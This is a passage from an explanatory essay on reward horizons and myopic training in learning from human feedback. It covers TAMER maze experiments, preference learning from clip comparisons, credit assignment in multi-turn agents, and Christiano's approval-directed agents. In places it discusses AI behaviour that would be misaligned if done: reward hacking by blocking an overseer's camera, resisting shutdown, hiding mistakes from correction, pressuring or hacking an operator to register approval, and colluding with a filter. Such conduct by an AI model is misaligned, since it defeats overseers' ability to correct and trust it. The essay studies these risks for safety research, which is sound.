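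Comparing an action with the agent's current behaviour is useful for teaching a robot to follow a ball, but it could undo MONA's protection. Once an agent reliably pushes in a second block whenever the camera is blocked, blocking the camera has a positive advantage under an accurate forecast of the agent's score, so a one-step learner will learn to do it. The protection holds only if the overseer's ratings reflect what she understands and wants, not just what the agent will score. The safest option that Farquhar and colleagues list is for her to predict how she would finish the task herself, though they think this is probably too restrictive. They expect it will often be better for her to assume that the agent will carry on, and to judge the action without seeing what the agent does next.

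## Why human reward needed short horizons

By 2012, several groups had trained agents on live human reward, and all of them discounted later rewards more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. With a hand-written reward, researchers rarely set γ below 0.9. For human reward, Isbell and colleagues used 0.7 with Cobot, and Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75 in their simulated kitchen, so praise ten steps away counted for about 3% and 6] as much as immediate praise, respectively. Other projects used 0.75 or 0.9. Pilarski and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in a controller for a prosthetic limb, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one. TAMER was the extreme case, with γ = 0.

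Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, in their 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They collected the figures, some of them by email, and suspected that the pattern was related to how much praise people give.

### More praise than blame

In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiment, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over whole sessions, about 70% of signals were positive. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. All but one had given more positive reward than negative, and the exception, a mountain car trainer, had given equal amounts. The trainers who gave mostly positive reward included eight whose Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game, and many of those agents averaged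 less than one.

If a generous trainer adds half a point to every rating, a TAMER agent is hardly affected, because the order of the actions stays the same. But an agent that adds up feedback over time gets the extra half point on every step, so it gains simply by keeping the session going.

Trainers may not intend their signals to be added up. In a virtual animal-training task described in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people's feedback was better explained as comments on each action than as rewards for the learner to maximize. This was true both when they rated isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later compared the same two accounts in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* and, as their title suggests, favoured communication. Someone who says "good" when a dog takes a correct step means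 that the step was correct, not that the dog should go back and repeat it, but a far-sighted learner can collect more reward by repeating it.

### A loop worth more than the goal

A *positive circuit* is a loop of behaviour that collects net positive reward each time round. In the maze, the robot could step towards the goal, step back, and repeat, like the agent in the 8-by-5 grid. If the trainer gives +2 for the good step and −1 for the bad one, the loop earns an average of 0.5 per step. Such a loop closely resembles multi-step reward hacking, though the trainer may have meant all the praise in it.

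At γ = 1, the loop is worth an infinite amount, and no finite reward for reaching the goal can compete. At γ = 0.99, a loop that pays 0.5 on every step is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

(The 2012 paper misprints this sum as 100.) Suppose the trainer also gives 0.5 for each of the 19 moves on the shortest route, plus a bonus of 10 for the move that reaches the goal. The moves are worth about 8.7 and the bonus, discounted over 18 steps, about 8.3, so the whole route is worth about 17. The robot earns far more by going round in circles. To make the goal more attractive than the loop, the trainer would have to raise the bonus to about 50. If each key press gives +1, she would have to press the key about fifty times for a single move that lasts 800 milliseconds.

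She needs a much smaller bonus if the horizon is shorter. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5 and the route about 5.8, so a bonus of 10 is enough. At γ = 0, she needs no bonus. If she gives 0.6 for moves along the route and 0.5 for everything else, the robot takes the route, because it only compares the ratings in its current cell.

The loop has the higher return at high γ because the maze is an *episodic* task, meaning that an attempt ends at the goal and rewards from later attempts don't count towards that attempt's return. Reaching the goal therefore ends the praise the robot can collect in that attempt. Researchers had discussed such loops in work on hand-written rewards, including a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm on learning to ride a bicycle. As far as Knox and Stone knew, they were the first to connect the problem to human reward.

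One way to remove every positive circuit is to make all feedback negative. The robot would then go to the goal quickly to end the punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this approach because it assumes that every way of ending the task is good, and they wanted the trainer to decide which ones are.

### Raising the discount factor

Knox and Stone first tested their explanation on feedback they already had. They built 19 fixed models of human reward from the logs of the 19 mountain car trainers. They used each model to train agents at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, with a version of Sarsa that looked up to three steps ahead. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, and the researchers measured its performance over the last 500 attempts.

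At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top of the hill. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same loop until time ran out. For every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents at γ = 1 had done well at the task early in training, but their performance collapsed as they got better at collecting predicted human reward.

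Knox and Stone acknowledge a weakness in this analysis. The trainers had been teaching TAMER agents and would probably have rated a far-sighted agent differently, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people taught the maze robot live, with the same γ that the robot used to choose its moves.

The trainers came from Mechanical Turk, and each was randomly assigned to a robot with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They steered the robot to the goal themselves three times and then practised giving feedback. The real session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 in each group.

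Success declined as γ rose. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare how many robots reached the goal all five times. Robots with γ = 0 did significantly better than those with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325), but not those with γ = 0.7 (p = 0.4444). These p-values are consistent with 10 of 10 robots reaching the goal every time at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. So the experiment supports a short horizon, but it can't distinguish complete myopia from a horizon of a few steps.

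Trainers adapted to their robots. At γ = 0, all gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more blame. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported getting little response to reward: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Within each group, the robots that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers had given the most praise relative to blame. The praise-to-blame ratio above which no robot reached the goal also fell as γ rose. This pattern makes more sense if praise was keeping the robots from the goal than if it simply reflected good performance.

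Because the maze has only 30 cells, the researchers could check each trained reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (The article's summary gives 86.6%. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7%, but the other two papers report that figure as the share of trainers who gave more praise than blame.) Even among trainers who gave mostly blame, half created a positive circuit.

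The robots trained at γ = 0 did best, even though every one of their models contained a positive circuit, a loop with positive total reward. The circuits made no difference because a robot that considers only the next step never adds up the reward around a loop. At γ = 1, a positive circuit guarantees that the reward-maximizing policy never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.9 or 0.99, a circuit keeps that policy from the goal only if it is worth more than the route to the goal, so the number of models with circuits does not by itself prove that circuits caused every failure at those values.

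### Sending the robot back to the start

Knox and Stone also found a solution that keeps the long horizon. They changed the maze from an episodic task to a *continuing* one. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and its return kept counting later rewards. The task never ended for the robot, though the trainer could still see separate runs.

This works because of a difference in the arithmetic. Suppose that a generous trainer adds a constant c to the reward for every step. If the task never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the best policy stays the same. In an episodic task, it adds

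c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

to an attempt that lasts n steps, and this amount grows with n. In the earlier example, 0.5 a step came to 50 for the loop but only 8.7 for the route. Once the route leads back to the start, the robot collects 0.5 a step forever whichever it chooses, and on the route it also collects a bonus of 10 every 19 moves. The route is then worth about 98, compared with 50 for the loop.

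To test this, the researchers used VI-TAMER, the algorithm from the earlier maze experiment. It combines TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback with value iteration, sweeping over all 30 cells about 40 times per step. The robot therefore acts almost optimally for the feedback the model currently predicts, so its failures come from the objective rather than poor planning. At γ = 0, VI-TAMER is equivalent to TAMER.

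After exclusions, 107 people trained robots in the continuing maze. The robots did about equally well at every discount factor (γ) below 1, with the highest rate of full success at γ = 0.99. Even the difference between 0.99 and 1 was only marginally significant (p = 0.0574). Success was no longer associated with less praise, and at γ of 0.9 and below, the more successful robots had received more praise relative to blame.

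Since a long horizon did not clearly help the robots learn the route, Knox and Stone looked for other benefits. They took the robots that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps and started each one from ten cells off the best route that it might never have visited during training. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten cells within 100 steps, and robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often. The discount factor may not explain the whole difference, because robots with different discount factors may have explored different cells during training.

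The researchers then blocked the usual route two cells below the goal:

| γ during training | Trainers | Robots that reached the goal five times | Of those, robots that found a way round the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

None of the robots trained at γ = 0 or 0.7 found a way around the obstacle, which fits Knox and Stone's view that myopic feedback conveys which actions to take but not what goal to reach.

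Ten of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 failed this test too. A long horizon allows a trainer to convey a goal, but she may still convey only a route if she gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one. Some trainers described their strategy in roughly these terms. Still, Knox and Stone thought the result suggested that an agent might one day learn a much better policy than its trainer had in mind. They saw this as the main reason to keep working on long horizons, while the designers of MONA see it as a reason to avoid them.

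Another argument for short horizons is that if trainers' feedback already takes the future into account, an agent that adds up that feedback over time counts the future twice. Letting the task continue does not prevent this double counting, yet 19 of 23 robots learned the continuing maze at γ = 0.99. In this maze, then, either trainers' feedback contained little about the future or counting it twice did little damage, and the way the task ended seems to have mattered more.

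### Larger worlds and a pit

VI-TAMER can update every cell equally often only because the task has so few. In a large task, an agent has to spend most of its computation on situations it can reach soon. Knox and Stone imitated this with a version called aVI-TAMER, which considers possible 40-step paths from the robot's current position and so updates nearby cells more often than distant ones, which they call *local bias*.

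In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, the median robot took 250 steps to first reach the goal with aVI-TAMER and 70 with VI-TAMER. aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per step (a median of 589, against 4,800), but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference. They calculate that four times as many updates would have extended aVI-TAMER's exhaustive search by less than one step.

The researchers suspect that excess praise is again the cause. All values start at zero, and praise raises the values of cells near where the robot has been. Distant cells stay at zero and look worse, so the robot keeps returning to familiar ones. The trainer can't praise moves near the goal until the robot makes them, so the robot has to reach the goal before it can learn that the goal is worth reaching. Designers could encourage exploration by starting with high predictions for unfamiliar moves, but much of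 that exploration would go against the trainer's feedback, and she might conclude that the robot was unable to learn.

With local bias, making the maze continuing no longer clearly improved performance overall, but it may have made learning more stable. Among robots that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing maze, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one, a marginally significant difference.

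Knox and Stone repeated the mountain car analysis as a continuing task, again using a learner with local bias. The agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99, but they still performed especially badly above γ = 0.9. The best average was at γ = 0.7, where agents were 8.4 steps faster than at γ = 0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

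In the last experiment, the researchers added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, a trainer could no longer succeed by punishing everything, because the robot could end the punishment sooner by falling into the pit. In the continuing version, both the pit and the goal sent the robot back to the start. At γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER robots in the continuing maze did better on all three measures of success than either VI-TAMER robots in the episodic maze or aVI-TAMER robots in the continuing maze. Four of these six differences were significant at the 5% level.

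In the episodic maze with the pit, robots using aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, were more likely to reach the goal ten times than robots using VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365). The other two measures showed no significant difference. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER did better because it was less likely to find the positive circuits, and so less likely to achieve an undesirable objective.

I think this result deserves more attention. An objective can look safe because the agent is not yet good enough at pursuing it. The same thing happened within individual training runs in mountain car, where agents did well before they collapsed.

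### Tasks that end at a goal

Knox and Stone recommend that the agent either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal. They suggest myopic learning for current applications, where local bias is probably unavoidable, and long horizons for research. In 2025, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* still listed positive circuits as a risk of too much praise and left a more robust algorithm to future work.

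The argument from positive circuits is strongest for tasks that a trainer wants the agent to finish, where finishing also stops the reward. It gives much less reason for myopia when the aim is to keep going, because an agent that balances a pole for longer to collect more praise is doing what its trainer wants. In 2012, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would also be best for most other episodic tasks, because TAMER had already worked on Tetris, pole balancing and a simplified form of robot soccer. However, they had not compared discount factors on any of these.

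Many assignments for a language-model agent, such as fixing a bug, end when the agent finishes them. If an overseer gave mostly positive ratings to each step and training added them up, the agent could get more reward by dragging out the work. Myopic training would remove that incentive, but so might a continuing task or ratings that average around zero. Neither alternative would stop a far-sighted agent from blocking the camera in MONA's example, because doing so would increase its total reward whether or not the task ends and however rarely the overseer gives positive ratings. The maze and mountain car experiments therefore support using a short horizon for some tasks, as MONA does, but they do not test the main reason MONA uses one.

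## How learning from comparisons brought long horizons back

An agent that learns only while a person watches can learn to follow a ball, but mastering an Atari video game can take thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of what their agents did. They trained a model on the answers, used it to score every step, and had an ordinary far-sighted algorithm maximize the total score. TAMER also learns a model of human reward, but Christiano and colleagues noted that researchers had used it on much simpler tasks.

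### From clips to a reward for every step

People watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or skip the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

A neural network, r̂, gives each step a number. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to prefer the clip whose numbers have the larger sum, so that the probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

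P(1 over 2) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂))

where Σ₁ r̂ is the sum over the steps of clip 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores that works much like Elo ratings in chess. If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability of choosing the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize

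r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(s₁, a₁) + γ² r̂(s₂, a₂) + …

TAMER would count only the immediate score, but Christiano and colleagues also counted later ones, setting the discount factor γ to 0.995 for simulated robots and 0.99 for Atari games. For the robots, a score 200 steps away counted for 37% as much as an immediate one. The robot clips that people compared covered only 15 to 60 steps, so the agent was optimizing well beyond the length of any clip.

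With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each, and the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

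Long horizons had led Knox and Stone's agents into positive circuits, but these agents mostly avoided them. Comparisons remove one cause of such circuits, because a generous person can't prefer both clips. Comparisons still leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to average zero. They also removed all variable-length episodes. A robot that fell over received a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the Atari agents got no signal when a game ended. The researchers did this because endings can reveal information about the task, but it also made the task continuing from the agent's point of view, which is how Knox and Stone had fixed the problem in their maze.

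### What a choice between clips means

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people compare clips by *partial return*, the total reward inside each clip. The instructions to contractors encouraged this: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted that people usually choose this way. They imagined one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower partial return because it contains the only damage, but they suspected that most readers would prefer it.

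They proposed that people instead compare clips by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Regret depends on the *optimal advantage*:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The stars mean that the agent acts optimally from then on. The best action in a state has an optimal advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative one. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' optimal advantages. Unlike the advantage in COACH, the optimal advantage stays the same as the agent learns, because it compares an action with the best possible behaviour.

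If each move in the maze has a reward of −1, two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2. A person who judged by partial return would be indifferent between them. But the moves towards the goal have a total regret of 0 and the moves away have a total regret of 4, because each move away wastes one move and requires another to undo it.

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people on Mechanical Turk, who watched a vehicle make deliveries in a grid world. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted using regret led to better behaviour. But a person can compare clips by regret only if she knows roughly what the best behaviour is. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires her to understand how the whole environment works, and proposes a model of choice between regret and partial return.

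Instructions can also change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some people each clip's partial return or regret and taught others to calculate one of them. Both methods moved people's choices significantly towards the measure they had seen or learned. When the researchers taught people in one grid world and asked for comparisons in another, the teaching carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was more tiring to work out. So people can learn to look ahead when they compare clips, but it takes effort, and they may not keep doing it when the task changes.

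### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people choose by regret, the fitted function r̂ isn't a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that both accounts of choice add up one number per step and compare the sums. Fitting the usual formula to choices based on regret therefore produces an approximation of A*, even if the programmer calls it a reward. (Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2024 conference version.)

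An agent that maximizes the long-run sum of the exact A* still behaves optimally. The best action always scores 0 and no action scores higher, so the highest possible total is 0, which the agent gets by taking the best action every time. This is true for any discount factor. Counting the future twice is also not a problem, because every later score on the best path is 0.

The fitted approximation is less safe because comparisons don't determine its overall level. Suppose that the fit is perfect except that it adds 1.5 to every step in the maze:

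| Behaviour | Sum of optimal advantages | Sum with 1.5 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| One move towards the goal | 0 | 1.5 |
| One move into a wall | −1 | 0.5 |
| One move away from the goal | −2 | −0.5 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | 1 |
| The 19-move route to the goal | 0 | 28.5 |

Adding 1.5 to the score for every step raises the total for every five-step clip by 7.5, so the differences between clips and the predicted choices stay the same. A greedy robot, which takes the action with the highest score in its current cell, still heads for the goal. But a robot that adds up scores now gains a point each time it steps forward and back, and at γ = 1 it can do this forever. Even at γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50 and the route to the goal only about 26. More comparisons of equal-length clips would not help, because they fit equally well with or without the extra 1.5. Adding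 a large negative constant instead would make this robot end the episode as fast as it can.

Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters in 90 grid worlds, using a program instead of human raters to choose between clips by regret. They varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and the amount of noise, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run they compared an agent that acted greedily on the fitted function with one that maximized the function's long-run sum.

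The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could use the loop with the highest total score to predict which agent would do better. If that total is positive, the agent that adds up scores never finishes the task, and if it is negative, the agent always finishes. Whether finishing helps or hurts depends on whether the task is supposed to end. In the other two runs, both agents were nearly optimal. Mistaking an advantage for a reward was therefore usually harmless here, but these worlds had at most ten cells, and the simulated raters knew the optimal policy.

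One remedy is to let clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. Adding a constant to the score of each earlier step then raises the total less for clips that reach the end sooner, so the constant no longer cancels out. In 30 mostly larger grid worlds, this change improved the poor performance of agents that added up scores but made little difference to greedy agents. It moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not to zero.

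Knox and colleagues prefer acting greedily. A fitted advantage already ranks the actions, so further reinforcement learning uses extra computation and experience, and it can make the agent seek or avoid the end of the task for no good reason. Their argument depends on people choosing by regret. If people chose by partial return instead, r̂ would be an ordinary reward, and a greedy agent would fail at any task that requires giving up something now for more later. Knox and colleagues also see some appeal in the standard method because it can work under either account of how people choose.

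The standard method can fail badly if the fitted function captures value instead of advantage. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect after it ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens if people choose this way and the fitted reward depends only on the state. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves from shared starting states, the fitted reward for each state equals the state's value, V*, plus a constant. An agent that adds up these rewards can then collect V* repeatedly by staying in a promising state, whereas under the exact optimal advantage, wasting time there would lower its total.

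Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states. A waiting state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and a goal gives a large reward M but sends the agent back to wait for a long time. If the fitted reward for the stepping stone is as little as M/20, and the wait is long enough, the agent maximizes its fitted reward by staying on the stepping stone forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. They see the same pattern in an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 to play Montezuma's Revenge. That agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

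A one-step agent would not have this problem in the three-state example. If it always chose the action whose next state had the highest expected V*, it would move from the stepping stone to the goal. The problem here comes from adding up the scores, whether the comparisons yield an advantage or a value.

### A whole response as one action

When developers train a chatbot on preferences, people usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt. A reward model gives each response a single score, which training maximizes separately for each response. Knox and colleagues observe that the published methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 all work this way. If a response counts as one step, the clips being compared are one step long and the discount factor γ is 0.

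They call setting γ to 0 an unexplained decision, because a conversation has many turns and rewards are normally summed over all of them. If people choose by partial return, one-step clips also contain no information about the right discount factor, since there is no later reward to discount. If the scores are optimal advantages, however, acting greedily on them is correct whatever the discount factor. The code stays the same, but setting γ to 0 is no longer arbitrary. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a training method on a similar idea, using negative regret as the score because people look ahead when they give feedback.

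This kind of preference training looks ahead within a response but is myopic across turns. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard algorithm called PPO can give it zero reward until the last token, then the score for the whole response. The opening sentence of a flattering answer therefore gets credit for the whole answer's score. But a question in the first turn that makes the user easier to please in the third gets no credit for that effect unless the rater foresaw and rewarded it.

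Adding up the same scores over a whole conversation would bring back the problem with constants. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A far-sighted chatbot might therefore prolong some conversations and cut others short for reasons unrelated to any rater's preferences.

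One way to avoid this would be to have people compare whole stretches of conversation. As far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers have not yet widely used such multi-turn comparisons in training. Using regret to fit a reward to these comparisons would be difficult at this scale, because the known method has to re-estimate the optimal advantage every time the reward model changes.

### Outcome rewards across many turns

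Long horizons returned to language models through another kind of feedback. An agent takes many turns to fix software or search the web, and a program can often check the final result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that many methods for training such agents give one reward for the whole attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that an attempt can take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

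A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same task and compares their results. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) gives the outcome-only version for an agent that talks to a simulated user. If attempt k earns a final reward Rₖ of 0 or 1, its advantage is

Aₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

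Every token the agent wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so the first turn gets as much credit for the result as the last, just as it would with γ = 1. As in COACH, the advantage compares the agent with its own current behaviour, but it is computed from outcomes rather than a person's judgement.

This way of assigning credit is crude. In Zhang's example, a single wrong tool call in turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (2026), *TreeHCA* (2026), *VETTA* (2026) and *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) try to be more precise by giving separate credit to parts of an attempt. *Towards Better Agents* also proposes a method that uses the user's reactions.

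| Source | What gets its own credit | Where the credit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | Each stretch between tool calls | An estimate of how much the stretch contributed to the checked answer |
| *TreeHCA* | Each turn | Whether the continuations explored from that turn succeed or fail |
| *VETTA* | Each turn and each token | Learned estimates of value at both levels, combined in one update |
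| *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* | Each attempt and each step | Results weighted by the task's difficulty, plus comparisons of similar steps |
| *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* | Everything the agent does between two user messages | The final result, plus the user's next reaction |

Estimating a turn's contribution is hard even with a reliable final check. The cleanest approach is to restore the exact situation before the turn, try a different action and compare the results. When that isn't possible, the transcript may not be enough to tell what the turn contributed. Zhang constructs two cases with identical transcripts and rewards where the same action helps in one and does harm in the other, because the result depends on something the transcript leaves out.

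In most of these methods, a turn's credit still depends on how the whole attempt turns out, so the optimization horizon remains long even though each turn gets its own credit. Suppose the block-pushing robot from MONA's example were trained with TreeHCA, and attempts scored higher after it blocked the camera. Continuations from that move would do better than the others, so the move would receive positive credit of its own. With GRPO, the move would share its credit with every other move in the attempt, including many irrelevant ones. More precise credit assignment could therefore help an agent learn a multi-step reward hack faster, for the same reason it helps the agent learn the intended task.

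## Approval-directed agents

Before he helped develop the method of comparing clips, Christiano described an agent that does not sum rewards over time. In his December 2014 post *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It then does the same for the next action.

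Most thinking about AI safety at the time concerned agents that pursue goals, and how to give them the right ones. A goal-directed agent ranks actions by the outcomes it expects. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win, whereas Arthur plays the move it expects Hugh to think best, even if a better one exists that Hugh would not recognise. Hugh is therefore supposed to look ahead, and Christiano tells him to rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences.

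Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the decision can be no better than the weaker of the two could manage. Hugh might still want such an agent because Arthur predicts most of Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them, which lets one Hugh oversee many agents. The predicted Hugh can also think for longer than the real one has time to, with the help of computers, assistants and even hindsight. And he can judge very small decisions. If he rates each choice about which line of play to examine next, a program that makes billions of these choices could play much better chess than he does.

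### Why rate actions instead of outcomes

If Hugh tells a goal-directed agent to switch itself off halfway through a task, the agent has a reason to resist, because obeying may keep it from reaching its goal. Arthur compares shutting down with its other possible actions, and shuts down if it predicts that Hugh would rate that highest. Christiano discusses a similar case in a follow-up post, *Abstract approval-direction*. Hugh might make an exception for an emergency, depending on his judgement of what the agent knows.

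Christiano also expects mistakes in the setup to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work and somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people would correct it. Christiano's expectation is plausible while Arthur considers only ordinary actions. But if Hugh rates actions superficially, an agent that searches widely could find actions that merely look good, which is single-step reward hacking.

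Another attraction is that an action is easier to judge than a future. A person evaluating a whole future might have to weigh up billions of years in worlds that would be very strange to us. Christiano argues that she only needs to know what the agent knows to judge an action well enough to guide it. He imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the agent's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A, Hugh, the overseer, can guide the agent without finding out where the diamond is, provided he studies the same evidence for at least as long as the agent and prefers box A.

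Christiano later used the name *act-based agents* for approval-directed agents and two related kinds. One does what its user would tell it to do, and the other does what its user would prefer in the short term. He admitted that he could not say exactly how short-term preferences differ from ordinary goals. For example, a chess player has preferences about her next move, keeping her bishop, winning the game and the rest of her life, and he was unsure how far along this series the approach would stay safe.

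### Choosing the numbers

A TAMER agent can do well if it just ranks the actions correctly. For Arthur, the size of the ratings matters too, because it averages over the ratings Hugh might give.

In Christiano's example, Arthur estimates that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could prevent this by judging the decision on what Arthur knew, so that crossing an unchecked bridge gets a low rating even if the bridge holds. He could also make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. If a collapse gets 0, a safe crossing 1 and waiting 0.995, driving across still averages 0.99, so Arthur waits. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

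TAMER could have the same problem whenever the trainer sees something that the agent's features leave out, because the agent's model tends towards the average of her signals.

### Learning from a sample of cases

In 2014 Christiano considered several ways to define approval for Arthur. The easiest would use a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer could then use it to estimate how Hugh would rate an action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. If the system could handle only mathematically exact statements, someone would have to define Hugh's deliberation as a computation.

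Christiano was less comfortable with learning from examples and would not have used it where the stakes were high, though he later came to prefer it. In this version, Arthur keeps a statistical model of its observations and Hugh's ratings. Hugh can rate any action at any time, or give no rating. Christiano compares this with AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its total future reward and so has a reason to take control of whoever gives the reward. He argues that Arthur does not try to influence Hugh's ratings, because it only picks the action it predicts Hugh will rate highest.

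That argument is weaker if Hugh rates an action after it has taken effect, because an action that pressures him into praising it could then have a high predicted rating. Later that month Christiano proposed a definition that avoids this problem, in which the rating is what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action *instead of* letting Arthur take it.

Christiano later described a version that he thought programmers could write with existing tools. The agent usually acts without review, but with small probability the program withholds the action and sends a description of it to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. Training uses only these scores. If the agent cannot tell which actions the operator will review, its best policy is to choose every action as though she will review it. Christiano suggested that the overhead could be below 1%.

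### Letting the agent help its overseer

The scheme works best with a very capable overseer, and Christiano proposed producing one in stages by *bootstrapping*. An overseer who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than she is. That agent can then help her oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on.

If Hugh reviews only a sample of Arthur's actions, letting Arthur help with the reviews takes little extra design. While Hugh is rating an action, he can ask Arthur questions about it. Arthur's answers are also actions, so Hugh may have to rate some of them, again with Arthur's help.

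This looks like an endless regress, but sampling can keep it short. Suppose that Hugh asks 20 questions during each review. If he had to review every answer, one review would lead to 20 more, then 400, then 8,000. If he reviews 1% of the answers, each review leads to an average of 0.2 further ones, and the expected total is

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25

For the remaining answers, Arthur relies on what it has learned from earlier reviews. At first it won't help much. As it learns, Hugh's ratings should improve, which should also improve the data Arthur learns from.

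Bad advice could spread in the same way. Christiano's later design therefore has a second learner that can point out faults in the first one's proposals. He had also wanted a slightly weaker program to filter their answers before the operator saw them, but he dropped this because the stronger programs might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case he couldn't count on it being weaker. A rebuttal helps only if the operator hears it, and Christiano worried about proposals that threaten her, or that break into her computer and register approval before anyone can object.

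### Arthur and a TAMER agent

The two designs choose actions by almost the same rule, but the ratings come about differently:

| | TAMER | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent predicts | The trainer's actual signal, such as a key press | The rating an overseer would give after considering the action at length |
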